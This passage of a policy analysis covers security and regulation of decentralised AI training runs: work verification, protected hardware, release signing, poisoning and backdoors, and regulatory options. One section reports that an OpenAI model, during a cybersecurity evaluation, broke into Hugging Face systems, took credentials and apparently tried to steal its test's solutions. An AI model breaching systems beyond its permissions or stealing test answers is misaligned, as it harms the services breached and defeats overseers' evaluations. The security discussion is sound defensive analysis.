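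These checks work even if no contributor is honest, but the validators and the training cluster must be trustworthy. Some false scores may still get through, because contributors' machines ran the tests on code the model had written, and a range check alone would not catch a false score within the limits. Even so, contributors had little freedom, because they did not choose the problems or the model. A contributor who trains its own copy of the model and sends back an update has much more room to hide something.

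### Settling a dispute by repeating one operation

Checking contributors' work by re-running it ordinarily requires the coordinator to have powerful machines. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by researchers at the start-up Gensyn, describes a method that avoids this requirement. The coordinator gives the same task to two contributors and accepts the result if they agree. If they disagree, the coordinator acts as a referee and finds the exact point where their calculations diverged.

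Suppose the task has 10,000 training steps and each contributor saves a checkpoint every 500. The dispute then proceeds as follows:

1. Both contributors send hashes of their 20 checkpoints. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 500 steps.
2. They repeat those 500 steps and send a hash every 25 steps.
3. They repeat the 25 disputed steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies a single step.
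4. They send hashes for every operation within that step, such as each multiplication of two matrices. The referee finds the first operation where the inputs match and the outputs differ.
5. The referee performs that operation itself and rejects the result of whoever got it wrong.

The contributors repeat 525 steps, about 5 per cent of the task. The referee repeats one operation, which takes roughly a hundredth of the compute needed to run the model.

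This works only if honest machines produce exactly the same numbers, which they normally do not. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. With three significant digits, 1.00 + 0.004 rounds to 1.00, and adding another 0.004 still gives 1.00. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. Arun and colleagues wrote software that makes every type of chip add in the same order. The software slowed training of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by around 60 per cent on one common processor.

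Having two contributors do the same work already doubles the total computing time, so with the same slowdown, the total would be a little over three times that of unchecked training. Arun and colleagues compare this with cryptographic proofs, which let one untrusted party prove that it ran a program correctly. These proofs need no second contributor, but they take at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the program itself. Proving one training step of a model with only 125 million parameters takes about 15 minutes.

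Verde guarantees the right result if at least one of the contributors given a task is honest. That is a weaker assumption than an honest majority, but fake accounts can still defeat it. If one person secretly controls a fifth of the accounts and the coordinator assigns each task to two accounts at random, that person will control both about 4 per cent of the time and can submit matching false results without causing a dispute. Verde also verifies only that contributors followed the instructions. If the assigned data is poisoned, two honest contributors will reproduce the same backdoor, and their results will match.

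### Using weights on a machine whose owner cannot read them

Checks on submitted work cannot reveal whether somebody copied a file. Confidential computing could keep the weights secret by encrypting a protected area of memory, even against the machine's administrator. Remote attestation is the procedure by which the machine proves to the coordinator that this protection is on. In a training run, the process would go roughly like this:

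1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the contributor starts the training software, the chip calculates a hash of what it has loaded.
3. The coordinator sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs that number together with the hash. An old answer will not work because the number would be wrong.
4. The coordinator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the hash with that of the approved software.
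5. If both are right, the coordinator sends the weights through an encrypted connection that ends inside the protected area.

The software can then train on the weights without showing them to the owner, and it encrypts checkpoints before saving them. Attestation also helps protect integrity. If the approved software accepts only data with the right hash, the contributor cannot swap in other text, and the coordinator has less need to repeat the work.

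The owner can still switch the machine off, and a flaw in the approved software could expose everything. The coordinator also has to trust the manufacturer, which may be in another country from many of the contributors. The necessary features exist mostly in data-centre chips, so this approach would not have suited the consumer graphics cards used for Pluralis-8B.

Physical attacks are a particular concern for a shared run because each contributor has its machine to itself for months. Cloud companies use confidential computing mainly to protect customers from malicious software and curious administrators, in buildings where few people can touch the machines. Researchers have defeated such protections on some server processors by attaching equipment to the connection between the processor and its memory. If an attacker extracts a chip's signing key, ordinary software may be able to imitate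 a genuine protected machine, and the coordinator would send it the weights. In the hypothetical run, about 350 machines hold full copies, so one successful attack would be enough to steal the weights. If the weights were split, the attacker would have to compromise at least one machine in each group.

The slowdown in a shared run is unknown and hard to predict. Encryption adds time whenever data leaves a protected chip, so training that constantly moves data between chips should slow down more than training that does long calculations on each chip. Contributors in a low-communication run exchange updates over the internet only occasionally, but the eight chips inside one machine exchange data all the time.

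### Signing the model and recording how it was made

A hash shows whether a file has changed, if the user gets the original hash from a reliable source. INTELLECT-2's training cluster calculated a hash for every new checkpoint. Each contributor's machine then hashed the copy it had downloaded and discarded the file if the two hashes differed. Contributors could rely on the cluster's hash because it came through servers that the coordinator ran.

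A person who downloads a published model from a website needs more than a hash to check it against, because someone who can replace the model there may also be able to replace the hash. The developer can solve this with a cryptographic signature, signing the hash with a private key so that anybody can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder can still replace the file but cannot produce a valid signature for it without the private key. Signing takes seconds, but its security depends on the developer guarding the private key and on users knowing which public key is genuine. In a shared project, the coordinator could require several members to approve each signature, so that one stolen key would not be enough to forge one.

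A valid signature proves who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the model is safe. If one of the developers in the poisoning experiments had signed a model with a backdoor, the signature would still have been valid.

Provenance records cover the earlier stages. For each round of a shared run, the coordinator could sign a record with the hashes of the starting weights, the data assigned to each contributor, the updates it accepted and the resulting weights. Someone with the files could then repeat the averaging, which takes far less compute than the training, and confirm that the coordinator did it as claimed. If a contributor later turned out to be malicious, the coordinator could use the record to find which checkpoint to go back to. Subtracting the bad updates would not be enough, because every later round built on them. The record can still be false if a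 contributor lied about the data it used.

Reproducible training would provide stronger evidence. If a project published its data, code and records, and fixed the order of every calculation, an outsider could repeat the training and should get an identical file. Hardly anyone could afford to repeat a run of 2 × 10^25 operations, but outsiders could repeat randomly chosen segments. The updates can reveal the current weights, so a project that wants confidentiality before release would have to keep these records private until then or show them only to trusted auditors.

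### The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026

Many projects publish their official weights on Hugging Face, so a break-in there tests how well the published files are protected. On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face reported in its *Security incident disclosure* that an autonomous AI system had entered part of the company's production infrastructure and obtained several credentials used by its services. OpenAI later confirmed in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its own models had done this during a cybersecurity evaluation.

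Hugging Face found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with public models or datasets, and it reported that its software packages and container images (ready-made bundles of software) were clean. These findings are reassuring about the files people downloaded that month, but less so about repositories in general. The company disclosed the breach three days after the last recorded action, while it was still assessing whether partners' or customers' data had been affected.

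The intruder also seems to have had little interest in changing models. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later technical timeline, in which the AI system was trying to steal the solutions to its test. The absence of tampering is therefore weak evidence of what a saboteur with the same access could have done. It is unclear whether any of the stolen credentials would have let someone replace a public model.

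Users had to rely on the company's own investigation unless they could check a file independently. If the developer had signed the file with a key kept elsewhere, users could have checked it within minutes, whatever had happened to the repository. The signature would not have helped anyone who downloaded a model without checking it.

### Which security aims the methods meet

| Method | Faked or crude work | Backdoor from one contributor | Poison in the shared data | Theft by a contributor | Altered download |
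| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Robust aggregation | Yes, with an honest majority | Partly | No | No | No |
| Monitoring between groups of layers | Mostly | Not shown | No | No | No |
| Re-running samples | Likely, if repeated | Only if the sample includes it | No | No | No |
| Two contributors and a referee | Yes, if one is honest | Yes, if one is honest | No | No | No |
| Protected hardware | Yes, if it resists attack | Yes, if it resists attack | No | Yes, if it resists attack | No |
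| Signature on the release | No | No | No | No | Yes, if users check it |

None of these methods protects against poison in data that everyone was supposed to use. The coordinator has to look for it before training, as a single company would. Even then, 250 poisoned documents among billions are easy to miss. Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to monitor what a finished agent does, for example by requiring human approval for risky commands. That is reasonable for agents, but the developer of an open-weight model cannot make other people monitor theirs.

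An open run on ordinary machines can come fairly close to a company's level of integrity protection if the coordinator is willing to spend the extra resources. The coordinator can limit extreme updates, have a second contributor repeat a random share of the work, and keep both the signing key and the step that merges updates on its own machines. The risk of a hidden backdoor is still higher than at a company, because some of the contributors' work goes unchecked.

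Only protected hardware would help keep such a run confidential. Contributors would need suitable chips, and the coordinator would have to accept the risk of physical attack. A coordinator that cannot accept that risk has to split the weights or choose contributors it can hold to a contract.

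## Ways regulators could adapt the rules

A coordinator can use protected hardware, split the weights or vet its contributors. Each measure costs money and makes the project harder to join, so the coordinator may adopt none of them unless a rule requires it. Regulators have six main options. They can exempt open-source projects, make the coordinator responsible before training starts, give each duty to whoever controls the relevant decision, copy the EU's light regime for organisations that support open-source software, put duties on computing suppliers and model repositories, or ban large training runs that cannot meet a security standard.

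The same five questions help in judging each option:

- Is there somebody the regulator can oblige?
- Can that party do what the rule requires?
- Would the duty reduce a real risk of theft or tampering?
- What would it cost a small project?
- Would it work if the participants were in different countries?

The hypothetical run with 50 contributors would cross the EU's threshold even though each contributor supplies only 4 × 10^23 operations.

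### The 2026 dispute over open-weight models

In July 2026, the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 performed nearly as well as the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration considered acting against open-source models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). One idea was to sanction Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

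On 24 July, 25 companies and organisations published an open letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), that urged policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". Microsoft's copy of the letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 270 signatories as of 3 August, including Prime Intellect and Nous Research but not Pluralis or Covenant AI.

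Anthropic did not sign, and some people accused it of wanting a ban. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied this in a statement Anthropic published on 27 July. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good" and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals or hostile governments. He wanted mandatory safety testing before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities.

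The two sides agree on more than the accusations suggested. The signatories accepted that developers lose control of a model's weights once they release them, and that modified versions are hard to trace. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find flaws. Amodei doubted that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that an attacker might quickly turn a biological virus into a weapon, while developing a defence would take years.

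Neither side discussed who should guard a model while many parties are still training it. But testing before release, as Amodei proposes, is only useful if somebody can withhold a model that fails. In an open training run where every contributor has a full copy, they all already have the model when testing starts. A testing requirement would therefore need a rule about who may hold the weights before the test.

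### Exempting open-source projects or lightening their duties

The best argument for an exemption is that the rules would certainly burden projects but bring little benefit. No shared run so far has come near the thresholds, and people can already download better models than these runs have produced. Kryś and colleagues suggest judging decentralised training by its marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to what people can already do with existing tools. They think governments may not need to intervene if decentralised training stays well behind the leading companies and defences improve enough. They also see benefits that a heavy rule could put at risk. For example, people might let a shared project train on private data, such as records from their cars, that they would never give to a company.

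The Center for Data Innovation recommended adjusted reporting for open-source models, and the EU already exempts open models from some paperwork. Mozilla asked for clearer rules rather than lighter ones, though a framework written with the Open Source Initiative might well include lighter duties.

An exemption would be hard to administer before a model is released. At that stage, the project's open licence is only a promise, and a company could claim the exemption by announcing that it meant to publish. The regulator could demand a binding commitment to release the weights, but that would prevent the project from withholding the model if tests showed it was dangerous.

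The main objection is that an open licence does not affect whether somebody can steal or sabotage a model during training. Supporters could reply that a regulator can reduce the paperwork without reducing the protection. It could accept one report for the whole project, allow more than 30 days and require nothing from individual contributors. If a project publishes every checkpoint during training, the regulator could also excuse it from keeping them secret, but not from preventing tampering.

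A complete exemption keeps costs low but does nothing for security. It might also draw large training runs to the country with the widest exemption. Lighter reporting avoids both problems and could be combined with any of the other five options.

### Making the coordinator responsible before the run begins

Placing the legal duties on the coordinator gives the regulator one party to deal with and spares volunteers from filing anything. The EU comes close to this, as its guidelines usually treat a consortium's coordinator as the provider. California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would also have imposed duties before training began.

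The main change would be one of timing. The EU requires foreign providers to appoint a representative only before release, which is too late to protect the training run. A regulator could require the legal contact 60 days before the start of any run expected to exceed 10^25 operations. The notice could be short:

- the coordinator's name and an address for legal papers;
- the planned number of operations;
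- how contributors join and which parts of the weights they receive;
- who can stop the run and who decides on release.

A coordinator might object to being held responsible for 50 organisations whose machines it does not control. If coordinators faced a large penalty for any leak, sensible organisations might refuse the role and leave it to people who stay anonymous.

That objection justifies limiting the coordinator's liability, but not dropping its duty. The coordinator chooses whether contributors get the full weights and whether strangers can join. A rule could penalise it for careless choices about either, and protect it if it vetted a contributor and signed a suitable contract, which the contributor then broke.

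The rules need a fallback for runs with no declared coordinator. One option might be a public register of large runs, with a ban on knowingly contributing to a run that should be on it but is not. Checking the register would take a contributor a few minutes, and a regulator could act against contributors in its own country even if the coordinator was abroad and ignored its letters. This might work better than making everyone who supplies more than 5 per cent of the computing power responsible, which would catch nobody in the hypothetical run, where each contributor supplies 2 per cent.

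Small projects would spend almost nothing on compliance because they would stay below the threshold. Projects above it could easily name a contact, but the required security would be expensive. The hypothetical coordinator could comply if it admitted only approved contributors, but probably not if it sent full copies to anyone who asked.

### Matching each duty to whoever controls the decision

In *Responsibility follows control* (July 2026), Dries Buytaert, founder of the open-source web-publishing software Drupal, proposed dividing the duties. He argued that open weights separate roles that a company such as OpenAI combines. One organisation trains the model, a repository distributes it, somebody else fine-tunes it, and a product builder connects it to data and tools. Each could prevent a different kind of harm, so he argued that each should be responsible for the choices it controls.

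His comparison is with road safety. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and in many American states a bar can be liable if it serves a visibly drunk customer who then hurts someone. He once favoured a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but dropped the idea because the agency approves a drug for particular uses and a general-purpose model is not limited in this way.

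Buytaert was writing mainly about release and use, and he treated the model's developer as a single party in control of training. In a shared run, several parties divide that control as well. Applied to the hypothetical run, his principle might produce something like this:

| Decision | Who controls it | Matching duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which text goes into training | The coordinator | Check the data for tampering |
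| Who receives the weights | The coordinator | Identify recipients and limit the copies |
| What happens to a copy | The contributor that holds it | Guard it, report break-ins and delete it on leaving |
| Which updates enter the model | Whoever runs the merging software | Limit extreme updates and recheck a sample |
| Whether to release officially | The coordinator | Test the model and sign the files |
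| What people download | The repository | Show where the files came from and keep them intact |
| What the model can do in a product | The product builder | Restrict permissions and keep logs |

Dividing duties among contributors is fairer than holding the coordinator responsible for everything, and it asks people to do things mostly within their power. It also works reasonably well across borders, since each country can enforce the duties of contributors on its territory.

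Shared control makes it easy for each party to blame another. If the weights leak, each of 50 contributors can say the leak came from someone else's copy. Buytaert accepts that several parties may be responsible for the same incident, but this does not help a regulator that cannot prove who failed. One remedy is to make the coordinator responsible by default for every duty it has not assigned in writing to an identified contributor.

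The principle also doesn't specify how much security to require. A university department may control its copy of the weights but lack the money to defend it against professional hackers. In that case, the coordinator should not have sent the department a copy, so a well-designed rule addresses how the coordinator chooses contributors.

### A lighter regime for supporting organisations

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security rules for software and connected devices, and has a special category, "open-source software steward", for organisations that help maintain open-source software without selling it. A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that systematically supports the development of specific open-source products over a sustained period and ensures their viability. The products must be intended for commercial activities. Support can include hosting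 the code or steering the project, and some software foundations qualify as stewards.

Under Article 24, a steward must:

- adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development and covers how developers handle vulnerabilities;
- cooperate with the authorities on request, and show them the policy;
- report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting, to the extent that it is involved in the product's development;
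- report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development.

A manufacturer that breaks the Act's main security rules can be fined €15 million or 2.5 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Article 64(10) exempts stewards from administrative fines for "any infringement", but it refers only to the fines in paragraphs 3 to 9, and the fines for failing to report are in paragraph 2. This looks like a drafting slip, because the same provision excuses small manufacturers from certain late-reporting fines that exist only in paragraph 2. The European Commission describes stewards as exempt without mentioning this limit.

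The Act does not cover individual contributors who supply source code to an open-source product they are not responsible for. Hosting software on an open repository does not by itself count as putting it on the market.

Most of the Act applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities and incidents since 11 September 2026. Freshfields' *Cyber Resilience Act reporting obligations take effect on 11 September 2026* (2026) confirmed that date shortly beforehand. Stewards have until 11 December 2027, because their reporting duties come from Article 24, which applies from then according to Hannes Snellman's annotated *Art. 24 CRA*. The Commission adopted non-binding guidance on the Act on 27 July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy lists the same September 2026 and December 2027 dates after the guidance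 was published, and no amendment seems to have moved them.

For AI, a steward regime would suit a foundation that runs a project's servers without directing the training or earning money from the model. It would give the authorities a contact, leave volunteers alone and require little more than a written policy and occasional reports. Nobody appears to have formally proposed it for training runs. Even for software, the role is new enough to cause uncertainty. Heise's *Cyber Resilience Act* reported that a working group whose members include Microsoft, Siemens and Red Hat devoted its first paper to open questions about the role.

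The Act's rules for stewards do not transfer well to unreleased weights. They cover software whose source code is openly shared, whereas unreleased weights are not shared and, being numbers, may not count as computer code. The duties also suit flaws in public software, which developers can fix with an update that users install, but no update can undo a theft of weights. The Act even requires a steward's policy to promote sharing information about vulnerabilities within the open-source community. This is helpful for public code, but it could help a thief if the vulnerability was in a server that stored unreleased weights.

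Stewards can also have light duties because manufacturers have heavier ones. Manufacturers must check any open-source component they put into a product and deal with any vulnerabilities they find. Before a model is released, no manufacturer has put it into a product, so nobody makes up for a steward that does little.

A defender of the steward model could answer that it was meant to work alongside other protections. It could apply to projects below the computing threshold and, after release, to the integrity of the published files. Its rules on severe incidents would also suit a coordinator's servers during training. The Act also allows the Commission to set up voluntary security attestation, which a user or a public body could pay for. For example, a hospital that wanted to use a community's model could fund a review the community could not afford.

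### Duties on computing suppliers and model repositories

Large training runs need specialised chips, and a fairly small number of companies rent them out. These companies are easy to find and have legal departments, so regulators always have someone to impose requirements on. A supplier could check its customers' identities, guard its buildings and shut down a run on an official order. SB 1047 would have required cluster operators to be able to carry out such a shutdown for the largest customers.

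Kryś and colleagues want faster work on identity checks, monitoring of workloads and controls built into chips. They worry about "compute structuring", in which someone avoids a threshold by dividing a run among several cloud companies. These companies could look for machines that exchange large amounts of data with one another. But each company sees only its own part of the run, so they would have to share information about customers. A careful operator could also disguise the pattern by delaying the exchanges.

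A shared run poses the same difficulty even when nobody is trying to evade the rules. A supplier that watched for customers using 10^25 operations would miss all 50 contributors in the hypothetical run, because each uses a twenty-fifth of that amount. Lowering the trigger to 4 × 10^23 operations would catch them, but it would also catch any business that spent about half a million dollars on the same chips, and most of those businesses would have nothing to do with training a powerful model.

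A register of large training runs would make this easier. Suppliers could ask bigger customers whether their work was part of a shared run and, if so, check its registration number. A customer could still lie, but that would give the authorities clear grounds to act. Contributors who own their machines would not be checked. This gap matters more for networks of home computers than for runs that need thousands of data-centre chips.

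Repositories have a different role because they usually receive the weights at or after release. Buytaert would make distributors responsible for provenance and file integrity. A repository could require a signature on files presented as official, display the signature to users and record every file replacement. These measures would protect downloads but not the training run.

People could also distribute files through peer-to-peer networks that have no operator, but most users get their models from a few well-known sites, so protecting those sites would still help many people. A rule that required human checks of every upload could be hard for a small repository to follow, but software can check a signature in seconds.

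Suppliers and repositories already work across borders, but a contributor can rent chips in a country that requires no checks. Duties on suppliers and repositories are best used to support a rule on coordinators, because neither group decides how a training run is designed or who receives its weights.

### Refusing runs that cannot meet a security standard

A leak cannot be undone, and in a full-copy run many people have the model long before release. Of the six options, only refusing permission beforehand would prevent an insecure run above the threshold.

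SB 1047 would have required that somebody be able to stop a very large training run. Other proposals focus on release. *Beyond the binary*, from the Centre for Future Generations, recommends that developers open a model only when they have credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. One way it suggests they show this is with a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system meets a standard. A coordinator could make a similar case for the security of a training run.

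A licensing system was briefly under discussion in Washington in 2026. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, suggested an approach like the FDA's approval of medicines. The order that followed in June did not include the idea.

A workable rule would have to define the threshold and the standard. The standard could require that unvetted people cannot obtain a usable copy before the release decision and that somebody can stop the run. The rule should also hold the regulator to a deadline. A 30-day delay would cost the hypothetical contributors about $7.2 million in rent once they had reserved their chips, so the regulator would have to decide before they signed the contracts.

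One objection is that this effectively bans open full-copy runs above the threshold, because no known measure keeps the weights from contributors who use ordinary machines. The industry letter's signatories warned that early restrictions could drive innovation overseas. Buytaert argued that rules only the largest laboratories can meet may protect them from competition without making anyone safer.

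Supporters can reply that the ban would cover one design and leave several others allowed. The same 50 organisations could sign contracts, use protected hardware or train on a public supercomputer. Existing shared projects are far enough below the threshold to continue and still have room to grow.

The reply about competition is less convincing. A community of volunteers cannot easily become 50 vetted institutions, and protected hardware is untested in runs of this kind. The rule could also block a harmless project, because nobody knows before training how capable a model will be.

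Buytaert proposed a test for blocking a model's release that could limit such mistakes. Under it, a government would need clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier than closed models and other existing tools already do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger rather than move the release to another country. As of July 2026, he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition. Applied to a training run, the test would allow a government to refuse permission only if theft of the finished model would add substantially to the danger and the participants could not start again elsewhere.

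The evidence for that first condition would improve during training, so a regulator could let a run begin and phase in the standard as the model became more capable. The EU's Code already allows this.

### How the six approaches compare

| Approach | Somebody to oblige | Able to comply | Risk reduced | Cost to small projects | Across borders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exemption | Not needed | Yes | None | None | May attract large runs |
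| Coordinator | Yes, in every large run so far | Yes, with approved contributors | Theft and tampering | Very low below the threshold | Partly, through a contact and a register |
| Control of decisions | Several parties, if named | Mostly | Theft and tampering, with gaps | Moderate, because roles need sorting out | Fairly well |
| Steward | Only if an organisation exists | Yes | Mainly flaws and altered files after release | Low | Partly |
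| Suppliers and repositories | Yes | Partly | Hidden runs and altered downloads | Low, mostly through higher prices | Only where suppliers must check |
| Refusal | The coordinator, if it applies | Only with certain designs | Theft above all | None below the threshold, possibly prohibitive above it | Poorly if one country acts alone |

The coordinator approach strikes the best balance because it reduces the main risks and applies to a party that already exists. It fails when strangers launch a run anonymously, and checks by suppliers and contributors would be most useful in that case. Buytaert's principle works better for dividing duties under a coordinator than for replacing one, since a regulator that had to map every decision before acting would be slow.

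Refusal protects against the same thefts as a strict coordinator duty, but it acts earlier and has greater downsides. The case for it depends on how dangerous the model is likely to be. Preventing theft hardly justifies refusing a run that would produce a model weaker than the best public one, but the case is much stronger for a run that would lead the field.

None of the six options is reliable if large countries disagree. Amodei acknowledged that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and thought that China might cooperate on at least preventing biological weapons. Secure training would also have to be global, but this is less urgent for now because a shared run that moved abroad would still need thousands of advanced chips, and Kryś and colleagues expect export controls on chips to remain effective for the foreseeable future.

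### The two 2024 questions, rewritten for a shared run

The Bureau of Industry and Security planned to ask developers about the safeguards for their training runs and about the "ownership and possession" of their weights. A regulator could reword these questions so that a coordinator could answer them. The wording below is an example that no regulator has proposed.

> Illustrative question 1, on the training run: Who coordinates this run, and who can receive legal notices about it? Which people or organisations can change the training data, the software, the merged weights and the release files? What safeguards protect each of these from unauthorised changes? What share of the contributors' work do you recheck, and how?

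> Illustrative question 2, on the weights: Before release, who can obtain a complete and usable copy? How many holders have you identified, and how many others do you estimate there are? If no contributor has a complete copy, what is the smallest number of parties that could assemble one? How must holders protect their copies, and what happens when they leave? Who can stop the run, and who can withhold the release? What claims of ownership do you know of? "None" and "disputed" are acceptable answers.

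These versions cover facts about access and leave ownership until last, because a regulator can assess the risk of theft without knowing who owns the model. They also let a coordinator report what it does not know. Covenant AI could have answered the second question by reporting that it had at least 70 participants but did not know the exact number. Pluralis could have reported that no contributor had the full weights but that one party, the company itself, could assemble them. The Bureau would have learned more from either answer than from a statement about legal title.

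The coordinator would file for everyone, so contributors would only have to tell it about their own copies. It should be able to collect answers from 50 organisations under contract, although 30 days might be short for the first report. In an open run, some figures would be guesses, and the form should require the coordinator to label them.

The regulator would have to keep the answers confidential, because a list of everyone with an unreleased model would be valuable to a thief. It should also accept an honest "unknown" as a valid answer. If the reporting rule made it an offence to admit to unidentified holders, coordinators would have a reason to stop counting them. A separate security standard can still forbid coordinators to give the weights to people they can't identify.
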